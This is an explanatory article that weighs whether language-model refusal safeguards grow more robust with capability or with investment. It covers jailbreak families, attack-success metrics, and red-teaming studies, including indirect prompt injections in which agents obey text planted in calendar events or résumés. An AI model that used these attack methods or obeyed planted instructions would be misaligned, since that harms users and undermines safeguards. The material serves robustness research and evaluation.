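# Do refusal safeguards in language models become more robust as models grow more capable?

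## How models are made to refuse and how their resistance is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The training that lets them explain vaccines or repair code also lets them help with weapons, fraud or break-ins, so developers add safeguards, which are technical measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are inside the model and some are around it. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets harmful help despite the safeguards. Companies, academics and governments try to find jailbreaks before people who want that help do. They do this by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system, usually with its developer's consent, to find its weaknesses.

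OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most capable widely available model to date. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refuses 59%. Astra is clearly more robust, or resistant to attack, on that test, but it is much less clear that its greater capability is the reason. OpenAI credits new training techniques aimed at robustness. The choice of test prompts can also bias such a comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI expected those earlier models to score badly on it. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This guards against Astra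 having simply practised on the test, but the older models still face prompts aimed at them.

### From pretraining to refusal

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour, often many billions of them) until it predicts the next fragment of text well. A pretrained model does not consistently refuse requests, so developers add refusal training afterwards.

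The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, write or generate a good answer to each, and adjust the parameters to make those answers more probable. For a prompt x and an answer y made of fragments y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises the average of

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to each fragment given everything before it. Harm appears nowhere in this expression. Refusal enters through the data alone, because some of the prompts are harmful and the answer beside them is a refusal. It takes surprisingly few: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, puts the share at roughly 5% of the training examples for safe answers to roughly 95% of harmful prompts. That figure describes prompts that nobody has yet tried to disguise.

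Harmless examples matter as much as harmful ones in refusal training. The training set in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) combines 5,000 harmful prompts with 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of innocent requests that resemble dangerous ones. An experiment in *C-ΔΘ* (2026) trained six models without harmless examples, on about 700 refusals at a time, in five categories of harm. The models refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. A safety score based only on harmful prompts doesn't detect it, since a model that refused every request would score perfectly.

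Developers also use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. This can teach finer distinctions than imitation does, such as that a refusal with a safe alternative is better than a bare refusal, and that a useful answer is better than a needless refusal.

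The most recent approach uses models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI introduced one version, called deliberative alignment, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the procedure. A strong reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety rules, and produces its reasoning and a final answer. The developer then deletes the rules from the record, and a separate scoring model filters out poor examples. The model in training learns from the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers. Because it never sees the rules beside the prompt, it has to learn to recall them on its own. *STAR-1* (2025) presents an open dataset of this type, with rules that cover eight categories of harm and give an objective and response instructions for each.

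These methods change a model's internals in different ways. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied imitation of examples, imitation with reasoning, and preference training to three small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. They wanted refusals that do not depend on a few fragile internal components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. No method achieved all three on these models. Developers therefore often add adversarial training, in which they attack the model, usually with another model, and train it on the attacks.

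### Classifiers and the deployed system

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads requests, answers or the main model's internal signals and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds one. Staff write rules about which content is in scope, generate training examples from those rules, then train and test the classifier. They must also decide how broadly it should flag requests. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier set so broadly that it flagged almost every biology question, then narrowed it in August 2026 to let more everyday questions through. A flagged request can go to another model instead of being refused, an arrangement known as fallback. Fable 5's flagged biology questions go to Claude Opus 5, which is less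 capable in biology.

Classifiers differ in what they take as input. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers found that attackers could evade a pair of classifiers that checked the request and the answer separately. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text, while others had the model phrase its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. The replacement classifier checks each answer together with the request as the model produces the answer. To save computing power, the researchers also tried running a less demanding classifier on all traffic and a more demanding one only on suspicious exchanges. They tried a detector that needs even less computing power because it uses numerical signals the main model already computes.

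A model's robustness is separate from that of the deployed system, and published figures often measure only one of them. Anthropic's system card describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as one model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in high-risk fields, while Mythos 5 is for a few trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's card for Astra leave out the classifiers that protect the product. Even a paragraph of standing instructions can change the result. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it did better with the safety instructions used on Anthropic's website.

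The distinction between a model's trained refusals and the classifiers around it nearly disappears for open-weight models, because the person running the model can switch the classifiers off. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, basic techniques can also cheaply remove the trained refusals.

### Families of attack

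Most jailbreaks combine a few familiar techniques. Role-play and fiction put the request in a story or ask the model to speak as a character with different rules. Disguise translates the request, encodes it or puts it in a picture so that neither a model trained to refuse nor a classifier recognises it. Long conversations spread the request over many turns or build on what the model has already complied with. Automated search uses software to generate variations of a prompt and keep those that come closer to working.

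Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 such building blocks for the research organisation FAR.AI, mostly by adapting publicly available techniques. Even with restrictions on how they combine, the blocks yield more than 100 million distinct attacks. All of these are static, meaning that the attacker fixes the text of every message in advance, including follow-ups. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's behaviour. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but noted that they can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where static attacks tend to make little progress. A model that withstands static attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to adaptive ones.

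### Three meanings of "more capable"

The claim that safeguards improve "as models become more capable" can refer to parameter count, release date or benchmark score, and these measures can rank models differently.

Experiments can vary parameter count while changing little else, because some developers publish small and large versions of one open-weight model built by a similar recipe. Developers of the leading closed models seldom disclose parameter counts. Release dates are easy to establish, but later models also come with new refusal training, new classifiers and revised policies on what to refuse. A later model is also not always more capable. For example, Anthropic describes its Claude Sonnet 5 as less capable than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, for which it already had safeguards in place.

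Capability in the strict sense means how well a model performs difficult tasks, and it is usually measured with benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute uses GPQA, a set of hard science questions, when it compares capability with robustness. Benchmark scores are complicated by the fact that a single model can run at several levels of reasoning effort. Timm and colleagues ran their targets at high levels, partly because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. If an experimenter tests two models at different effort settings, a difference in their robustness may be due to the settings rather than to capability.

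### What the measures count, and what they miss

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests under attack, that obtain a harmful answer. Counting by attempt and counting by request give very different numbers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study allowed its own method 392 answers per request and counted the request as a success if the best of them passed, but it allowed the rival only one answer.

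The arithmetic of repetition explains much of such a gap. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k attempts fail. With p = 1% and k = 100, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63%. With 392 attempts, that chance rises to 98%. A safeguard that stops 99 attempts in 100 is therefore weak against someone who can use a script to make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon.

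Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show the effect without a jailbreak. They put 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta. When they sent each request once, their stricter automated judge classified none of the answers as harmful. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, it classified at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests, although some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated.

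Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula's estimate can be too low or too high. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so p rises with successive attempts. Attempts that rely on the same trick tend to fail together, so the hundredth adds little to the overall chance of success. A developer who notices the probing may also ban the account or patch the weakness.

Requests also differ in difficulty, which matters whenever someone applies the formula to an average. Take 100 requests with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every request has that same 1% chance, 100 attempts at each will break about 63 of them. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, and 100 attempts at each will break exactly one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N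 Sampling*, handle this by letting the success probability vary from request to request according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests broken is then approximately

1 − C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant and α depends on how many requests are nearly impossible to break. At α = 0.4, a value they use in a simulation, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken, a far slower collapse than the simple formula gives. They also found that rankings can flip. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack trailed another on a single attempt and overtook it by the fifteenth. Their model still treats repeated attempts at any one request as independent, so it corrects for uneven difficulty and not for an attacker who learns.

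For one of its tests, OpenAI reports how often the defender succeeds. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n allowed attempts. This is a harder standard than the average refusal rate, and a more realistic one when a single unsafe answer is enough to cause harm.

Another program nearly always judges which answers count as harmful. When Nguyen, Menon and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, the attack scored 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% with one that assessed the content of the answer. Of the 50 Vicuna replies they inspected, 31 had just translated the request back into English. A judge can also make a different mix of mistakes on each model, which can distort comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate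 on both, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. They also found faults in the requests. One widely used "harmful" set includes a question about how to do well on adult dating apps.

Partly for these reasons, testers of the best-defended systems often measure how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute compared two systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one, and more than seven hours in the other. This measure is closer to what a defender cares about, but it depends heavily on who is attacking. The 10-minute result used a weakness that was already public, so it excluded the time spent discovering that weakness. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in a bounty programme failed to find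 a universal jailbreak for one of their systems, but that experts outside the programme found some using automated tools and substantial effort. The time taken also doesn't show whether the extracted answer is correct or whether a novice could use it, a limit the Institute acknowledges.

The newest measure of resistance is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which Timm and colleagues define as one that succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field of misuse. They estimate the cost of finding one by random search. In July 2026 it was about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a model that yields no universal jailbreak, the method gives only a minimum cost, and the true cost could be far higher. The estimates assume that the attacker already has the researchers' software, so they are more useful for ranking models than for predicting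 what an attacker would spend. They also don't account for skill. When an experienced red-teamer put together 500 combinations by hand, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of 1,000 random combinations.

These figures mean little without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests a model refuses, because a developer can improve all of them by blocking more. That rate depends on which harmless requests the testers choose, and the test may leave out contested cases, such as a virologist's question that would also interest a weapon-maker. When a harmless question falls back to a weaker model, the user still gets an answer, so a count of outright refusals misses any loss in quality.

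## The view that more capable models are harder to fool

Proponents of this view hope that greater capability will make models more robust without increasing over-refusal. Most jailbreaks rely on the model mistaking a harmful request for a harmless one. A model that understands requests better should therefore comply with fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. For example, it should notice when someone claiming to be a novelist asks for exact doses, and still help with the plot.

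There are good reasons to expect more capable models to be harder to fool. A more capable model can connect the parts of a harmful request spread over a long conversation, or recognise the request in an obscure language. It can apply a general written rule to a case absent from its training data, whereas a weaker model may only have learned what past harmful requests looked like. A model that reasons before it replies can also use that reasoning to detect a trick. If this is right, improving the general abilities that customers pay for also adds some robustness without extra safety work.

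### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI made this argument for its first reasoning models, the o1 family. In the system card, OpenAI called them its most robust models to date and described their ability to reason as a new opportunity for safety. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) attributed earlier failures partly to models having to answer instantly and partly to how they learned the rules. Earlier methods used written rules only to label training examples, so the model had to guess the rules from the labels.

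OpenAI trained the model in three stages. It first trained the model to be helpful, with no safety data. In the second stage, which the previous section described and which is the core of the remedy, the model learned from reasoning that cited rules OpenAI had since deleted. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, in which a scoring model with access to the rules rewarded better answers. No human had to write the reasoning or the answers.

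In one published example of the intended effect, a user put a request for untraceable payment methods into a simple cipher and told the model not to print the decoded text. o1 decoded the request in its reasoning, cited the policy against helping people break the law, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, and refused. If a model had only learned to associate refusal with certain words, the cipher would have hidden those words from it.

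OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two tests. StrongREJECT combines harmful requests with known jailbreaks, and the score for each request averages only the worst tenth of the model's answers, as if the attacker already knew which jailbreaks work best. XSTest is the set of innocent requests that look dangerous. The o1 models improved on the best available combination of results on the two tests, with more resistance to jailbreaks and less over-refusal.

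This pattern fits the view that more capable models are harder to fool, but the comparison can't show that capability caused it, because the o1 models differed from GPT-4o in both reasoning ability and safety training. OpenAI wrote that developers can use gains in capability to improve safety. That is a weaker claim than saying the gains improve safety on their own, since developers still have to write the rules and train the model on them.

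### More computation at answer time

A month later, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did separate the two in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied how much computation two finished OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spent on reasoning before answering. They did not train the models on the attacks, and in most tests they gave no warning that an attack was coming.

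Most of their tasks were deliberately artificial. The model received an arithmetic problem along with a passage it was told to ignore. The attacker controlled that passage and tried to make the model answer 42, or the correct answer plus one, so it was clear whether an attack had worked. Some attackers filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Others used a language model that revised its message after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. Stronger attacks did better, but against an attack of any given strength, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the researchers planted hostile instructions in a web page. When the model did very little reasoning, slightly more sometimes helped the attacker, because the model has to be able to follow an instruction such as "give seven times the correct answer" before the attack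 can work.

The researchers ran 35 known jailbreaks on 60 harmful requests, and robustness rose almost steadily as the model reasoned more. But when they let an attacking model rephrase the requests freely, extra reasoning made little difference, and the attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to the scoring. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which left a general question that OpenAI's policies may well allow. The automated judge still counted the answer as a success because it was relevant to the original purpose.

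This is a fair defence of the model, but it also shows a limit to the argument that more capable models are harder to fool. However well a model interprets a request, it cannot detect an intention that the attacker has left out. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the safety rules to the law. In their comparison, more time to think helps a judge apply a clear law but doesn't make a vague law clearer.

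They also had forty red-teamers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. The red-teamers needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers replayed prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The longest reasoning roughly doubled the attempts an attacker needed, which is useful, but each average rests on only 20 successful prompts, and every attacker eventually succeeded.

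Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that induces a model to reason less, which makes other attacks more effective. The prompt worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers could watch for unusually short reasoning as a sign of this attack.

Later experiments added conditions to this result. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that smaller open-weight reasoning models also become more robust when the operator makes them reason for longer. But they found that longer reasoning consistently makes a model less robust if the attacker can see the reasoning. Presumably this is because harmful material can appear in the reasoning even when the model's final answer is a refusal. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra computation helps most when training has already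 made a model fairly robust, and that model size does not explain the pattern. On this account, reasoning amplifies the effect of safety training, so a model with little of that training gains little from reasoning for longer.

OpenAI's more recent system cards fit this reading. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 did better than its predecessor on known jailbreaks. The version that answers instantly did worse than its predecessor, partly because of grading errors and partly because of a real decline on requests for illicit help. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra repeats verbatim the 2025 card's statement that reasoning helps models resist attempts to bypass safety rules, though OpenAI credits Astra's jailbreak results to training. Astra also improved against adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training, which is better evidence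 of general resistance than a score on known prompts. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the card, points out that Astra's worst-case result over repeated attempts is still far from 100%.

### The capability-gap study

The OpenAI experiment compared a model with itself. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how much it matters that the target is more capable than its attacker. They used language models as the attackers, which let them score attackers and targets on the same scale. They tested more than 600 pairs, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. The targets ranged from open-weight models with half a billion parameters to closed models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

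All the attackers were open-weight models. The researchers first trained them further to remove their refusals, because a model that declines to write jailbreaks would look like a weak attacker. They then ran four attack methods that imitate human red-teamers. Two revise a prompt in response to feedback, one uses persuasion techniques, and one builds up to the request over a conversation. The researchers gave each method about 25 attempts at each of 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A separate judge model counted an attack on a request as successful if any attempt succeeded, and the researchers kept the result of the most successful method for each pair of attacker and target.

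They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from engineering to law and psychology. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Success tracked scores in the social sciences more closely than those in the natural sciences, and the researchers speculate that persuasion draws on the same abilities as the social sciences. For each target, they recorded the highest success rate that any attacker achieved. This rate fell slowly as the target's score approached 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly beyond that. A single curve accounts for 83% of the variation between targets, excluding four early Llama models from Meta that resisted attacks far better than their scores would suggest.

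Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a separate curve to each target. They worked in log-odds: the log-odds of a proportion p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit towards 100%. The capability gap between an attacker with score a and a target with score t is

δ = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t)),

and the predicted success rate s satisfies

log(s / (1 − s)) = mδ + b.

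The slope m is how quickly success rises with the attacker's ability. The constant b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when success is plotted as an ordinary percentage.

Qwen-2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 63%. As a target, its fitted values are m = 2.05 and b = 2.83. If the attacker is Mistral-7B, which scores 30%, the log-odds are 0.53 for the target and −0.85 for the attacker, a gap of −1.38. The sum 2.05 × (−1.38) + 2.83 is almost exactly zero, which corresponds to a success rate of 50%. An attacker with the same score as the target would succeed on 94% of the requests, and Vicuna-7B, which scores 21%, would succeed on 27%.

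An attacker with less than half this target's score still succeeds on half of the requests when given 25 attempts at each, so the steep fall in success does not start as soon as the target outscores the attacker. Success becomes rare only at much larger gaps. Beyond a gap of −3.5, roughly that between an attacker scoring 21% and a target scoring 90%, no success rate in the study exceeded 20%.

The best evidence for the gap as an explanation is that a curve the researchers fitted to the Qwen 2.5 models came close to the success rates they observed against closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which they had left out of the fit. When they repeated one of the attack methods on 50 requests that were more plainly dangerous, success rates were higher, but the curves kept their shape.

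However, the steep part of the decline comes almost entirely from closed models, whose developers may also have put more work into safety training. Among the open-weight targets, only Qwen-2.5-72B scored above the strongest attacker, and only by one point. The exam scores are also not quite comparable. The researchers tested the open-weight models without letting them reason first, but took the closed models' scores from published results. Since several of the closed models are reasoning models, this probably exaggerates the gap in scores between the two groups.

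The fitted curves also allow a cleaner comparison, between targets of different sizes in the same family facing the same attacker. For an attacker that scores 40%, they give a success rate of 91% against Qwen-2.5-7B and 71% against Qwen-2.5-72B, as the capability view predicts. With Llama 3.1 the order reverses. The rate is 38% against the 8-billion-parameter model and 56% against the 70-billion-parameter model, although the larger model scores 18 points higher on the exam. Some of this reversal may be an artefact, because Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which weak models often failed to produce harmful answers because they were not useful enough, which would make a small model look safer than it is. But it is hard to see why this would affect Llama and not Qwen.

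The constant b also varies a great deal. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 score 40% and 41% on the exam, yet an equally capable attacker would succeed on 14% of the requests against Llama 3 and 39% against Llama 3.1, a difference that capability cannot explain. The researchers suspect that Meta used adversarial training on Llama 3, and they accept that heavy safety training can move a model well away from the general trend.

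### From model attackers to people

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that attackers of fixed ability, such as humans, may become ineffective against future models. They represented a human by an assumed exam score of 89.8%, rather than testing human attackers, and calculated what would happen as target models' scores rose above it. The calculation assumes that current attack methods remain representative.

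The forecast is very sensitive to small differences between high scores on the multiple-choice exam. If future models follow the curve for Qwen-2.5-72B, the human attacker would succeed on 33% of requests against a model that scores 98%, and 11% against one that scores 99%. At that level, a one-point difference may reflect little more than faulty questions.

The forecast decline also depends on how one defines the gap. Of the several definitions the researchers tried, the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores fitted the existing data slightly better than log-odds did. On that definition, the gap between a human at 89.8% and a model with a perfect score is only 0.11. That is about a tenth of the gap between Vicuna-7B and Qwen-2.5-72B, so most of the forecast decline disappears. The researchers preferred log-odds because they expected it to describe very capable models better. They may be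 right, but they had no attackers in that range to test it on.

An exam score may also be a poor measure of skill at jailbreaking. The experienced red-teamer in FAR.AI's tests, whose hand-made combinations beat random ones by a wide margin, drew on knowledge of what tends to work. Someone who discovers a trick on one request can try it on the next and publish it for others, whereas the model attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' study started afresh on each request. The researchers acknowledge this difference, and note that some methods people discovered, including certain attacks over long conversations, do not emerge naturally from automated attacks but transfer well between models once found. A better method shifts the whole curve in the attacker's favour. A person's ability is also no longer fixed if they use a strong model to write the attacks, a point that the view of attackers' progress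 takes much further.

The view that more capable models are harder to fool is defensible only for an attacker who works alone, with familiar methods and a limited number of attempts. That probably describes most people who casually try to get round a refusal, so the narrower claim still matters in practice. It does not cover the organised or well-equipped attackers whom developers worry about most.

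### What the view predicts

New models nearly always come with new safety training, so finding that a new model resists attack better would fit almost any theory. Testing the capability view therefore requires a more specific prediction.

If this view is right, then of two models with the same safety training, the more capable one should comply less often when the same attacker makes the same number of attempts. The Qwen results fit this prediction, but the Llama results do not. Capability scores should also predict robustness reasonably well across developers, even without information about each company's safety work. The UK AI Security Institute found a weak correlation, which counts somewhat against the view. More capable models should also be more robust with their surrounding classifiers switched off, and against attacks that were not used in their training.

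For a single model, longer reasoning should help most when the rule is clear and the request contains some sign of its purpose, and help little when the attacker has removed every sign. Refusals of disguised harmful requests should rise without a matching rise in refusals of harmless ones, because better understanding should reduce both kinds of error.

The view's boldest prediction is that a team of red-teamers with unchanged skills and no AI assistance will need more and more time to break each new generation of models, even when the developer has added no new safeguards, and will eventually stop succeeding. If easy, publicly known attacks still worked on a highly capable model with little safety training, that would be strong evidence against the view.

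## The view that safeguards improve through investment, not capability

The UK AI Security Institute agrees that some safeguards have become much stronger, but it concludes that their strength depends mostly on "the effort and resource invested in developing, testing, and deploying defences" and little on how capable the models are. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests on more than 30 leading systems. Those tests produced no strong evidence that, without extra safeguards, more capable systems resist attack better.

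In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the Institute, Xander Davies (2025) recalls that when he entered the field, people thought slightly smarter models would understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful help. He has seen no evidence that this is the main reason safeguards have improved, though he accepts that more capable models "tend to be a bit better".

Investment here includes money, extra training, classifiers, the search for jailbreaks and the speed of fixing them. It also includes management decisions, such as whether to put the most advanced safeguards on all of a company's products or only some.

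### Ten minutes and seven hours

The Institute's main example compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Its experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, which the Institute describes as a 40-fold increase in expert effort. They used a publicly known weakness on the first system, and it worked 98% of the time. For the second they had to develop a new and more complex attack, which worked 89% of the time.

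The Institute still bypassed the safeguards on both systems, as it has on every other system it has tested. The answers it obtained with universal jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The Institute does not name the two systems or list the differences between them. It says that this kind of progress followed new layers of defence at several companies, including safety training such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. This is evidence about timing, and the later system may well have been more capable too. The Institute gives no benchmark score for either system, so this pair alone cannot show whether investment or capability explains the improvement.

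The public weakness makes the gap look larger than it is, but it supports the Institute's position in one respect. A company that leaves a known weakness unfixed has not done enough work on its defences, and it can fix the weakness without a smarter model.

### Uneven protection

The Institute's other comparisons bear more directly on the question. Each gives the expert time needed to find a strong universal jailbreak.

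| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The comparison within one model is the most informative, because capability is held constant. If general understanding were enough to make a model robust, a model that resists experts for five hours on biology should not fail in 10 minutes on other subjects. Davies attributes the difference to companies' dedicated work on a narrow set of requests. Some classifiers, for example, detect only one kind of misuse. Even within a defended category, the Institute found harmful requests that the system answered without a jailbreak.

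Effort may not explain the whole difference. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a category with few innocent uses is easier to defend, because the developer can block more of it without refusing ordinary customers. Biological weapons fit that description better than computer security, where defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. The same amount of work may therefore achieve more in biology.

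The gap between developers supports the effort explanation if the two models are about equally capable, but the Institute describes both only as recent frontier models. It says such differences usually result from how much a company has put into building, testing and deploying defences. The Institute works with several of these companies, so it knows more about this than most outsiders, but readers have to take its judgement on trust.

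The open-weight comparison is good evidence that capability alone is not a sufficient defence, but rather poor evidence that effort makes safeguards more robust. A developer could spend a great deal on safeguards that users can then remove, and it cannot patch a copy that someone else is hosting. The Institute mentions one possible exception, removing certain harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns it, but considers it unclear how precise or effective this can be in practice.

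### The correlation with capability

The Institute also plotted robustness against scores on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, for models from six developers. A straight line through the points slopes slightly upwards, so more capable models did a little better on average. The fit has an R² of 0.097. R² compares the errors of the fitted line with the errors of simply guessing the average every time:

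R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the robustness of model i, ŷᵢ is the line's prediction for it and ȳ is the average over all models. A value of 1 would mean that every point lies on the line, and a value of 0 that the line is no better than the average. At 0.097, capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models. The corresponding correlation coefficient is the square root, about 0.31.

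The data come from a public contest that the company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025 with the Institute's sponsorship. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes it. The contest tested 22 models in 44 simulated jobs as AI agents, meaning models that can use tools such as a database or an email account. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to manipulate the agents, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest.

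Capability only loosely predicted robustness in this test. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini are about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scores higher on capability benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly more robust. Release date predicted almost none of the variation in robustness. More reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini, a weaker effect than OpenAI had found on its own models.

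The correlation is also uncertain because it comes from only 19 models. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the measured value of 0.31 would run from about −0.17 to 0.67. At the top of that range, capability would account for 45% of the variation in robustness, and at the bottom, more capable models would be slightly easier to attack. The real uncertainty is probably wider, because models from the same developer share weaknesses. The result rules out a very close link between GPQA scores and robustness on this test, but a moderate link could easily exist. Davies also calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability.

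### Whether the contest measured refusal

Much of the contest tested whether assistants would follow instructions planted by an attacker, rather than whether they would refuse harmful requests. In one task, an assistant managed a user's calendar, and the attacker had to write text in an event listing that would make it delete the user's appointments. The assistant fails here because it treats a stranger's text as an instruction from its user. Deleting appointments is harmless when the user wants it, so training the assistant to refuse questions about weapons would not obviously help. In another task, an applicant hid text in a résumé to get a high score from a hiring assistant.

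Attacks of this type, called indirect prompt injections, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks that contestants typed directly to the agent. A model's average therefore depends heavily on how well it distinguishes instructions from material it is only supposed to read. Jobs in the prohibited content category, which included malicious code and scams, were closer to ordinary refusal, and direct attacks on them succeeded 4.8% of the time. But many of the rules in that category came from the instructions for the particular job, not from the developer's general policy.

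The UK AI Security Institute says its plot covers a range of malicious request categories, which makes it sound more like a test of refusal than most of the contest's tasks were. Refusal and the skill those tasks tested do overlap, since both require a model to notice manipulation. But someone who believes capability helps a model recognise a harmful purpose could accept the contest's flat trend and still expect a steeper one for requests about weapons.

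The contest is an equally poor test of the investment explanation. The Institute says that companies have made their clearest progress on biological misuse, but a classifier trained to catch questions about pathogens isn't designed to flag a deleted calendar. A company could therefore have led the field in preventing biological misuse without its models doing any better in these scenarios.

### Separating effort from capability

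None of these studies measured investment. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the variation that capability doesn't explain to effort, but it has no figures for each company's spending, staff or computing power to compare with the GPQA scores. Capability's R² of 0.097 leaves about nine tenths of the variation unexplained, and this remainder also includes chance, differences in design and the particular attacks that contestants happened to try, so it can't all be credited to investment.

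Some of the slight upward trend in robustness may be due to investment in safeguards rather than to capability. The companies that build the most capable models tend to have the most money for safeguards and the strongest reasons to use them.

Davies contrasts the modest trend in the contest with the 40-fold change between the two systems, but these results measure different things. The contest measures the share of a fixed set of attacks that a model withstands, while the 40-fold change is in the time an expert needs to invent an attack. If a model withstands only a few more of the fixed attacks, but those are the easy ones that experts try first, an expert could still take many times longer to break it.

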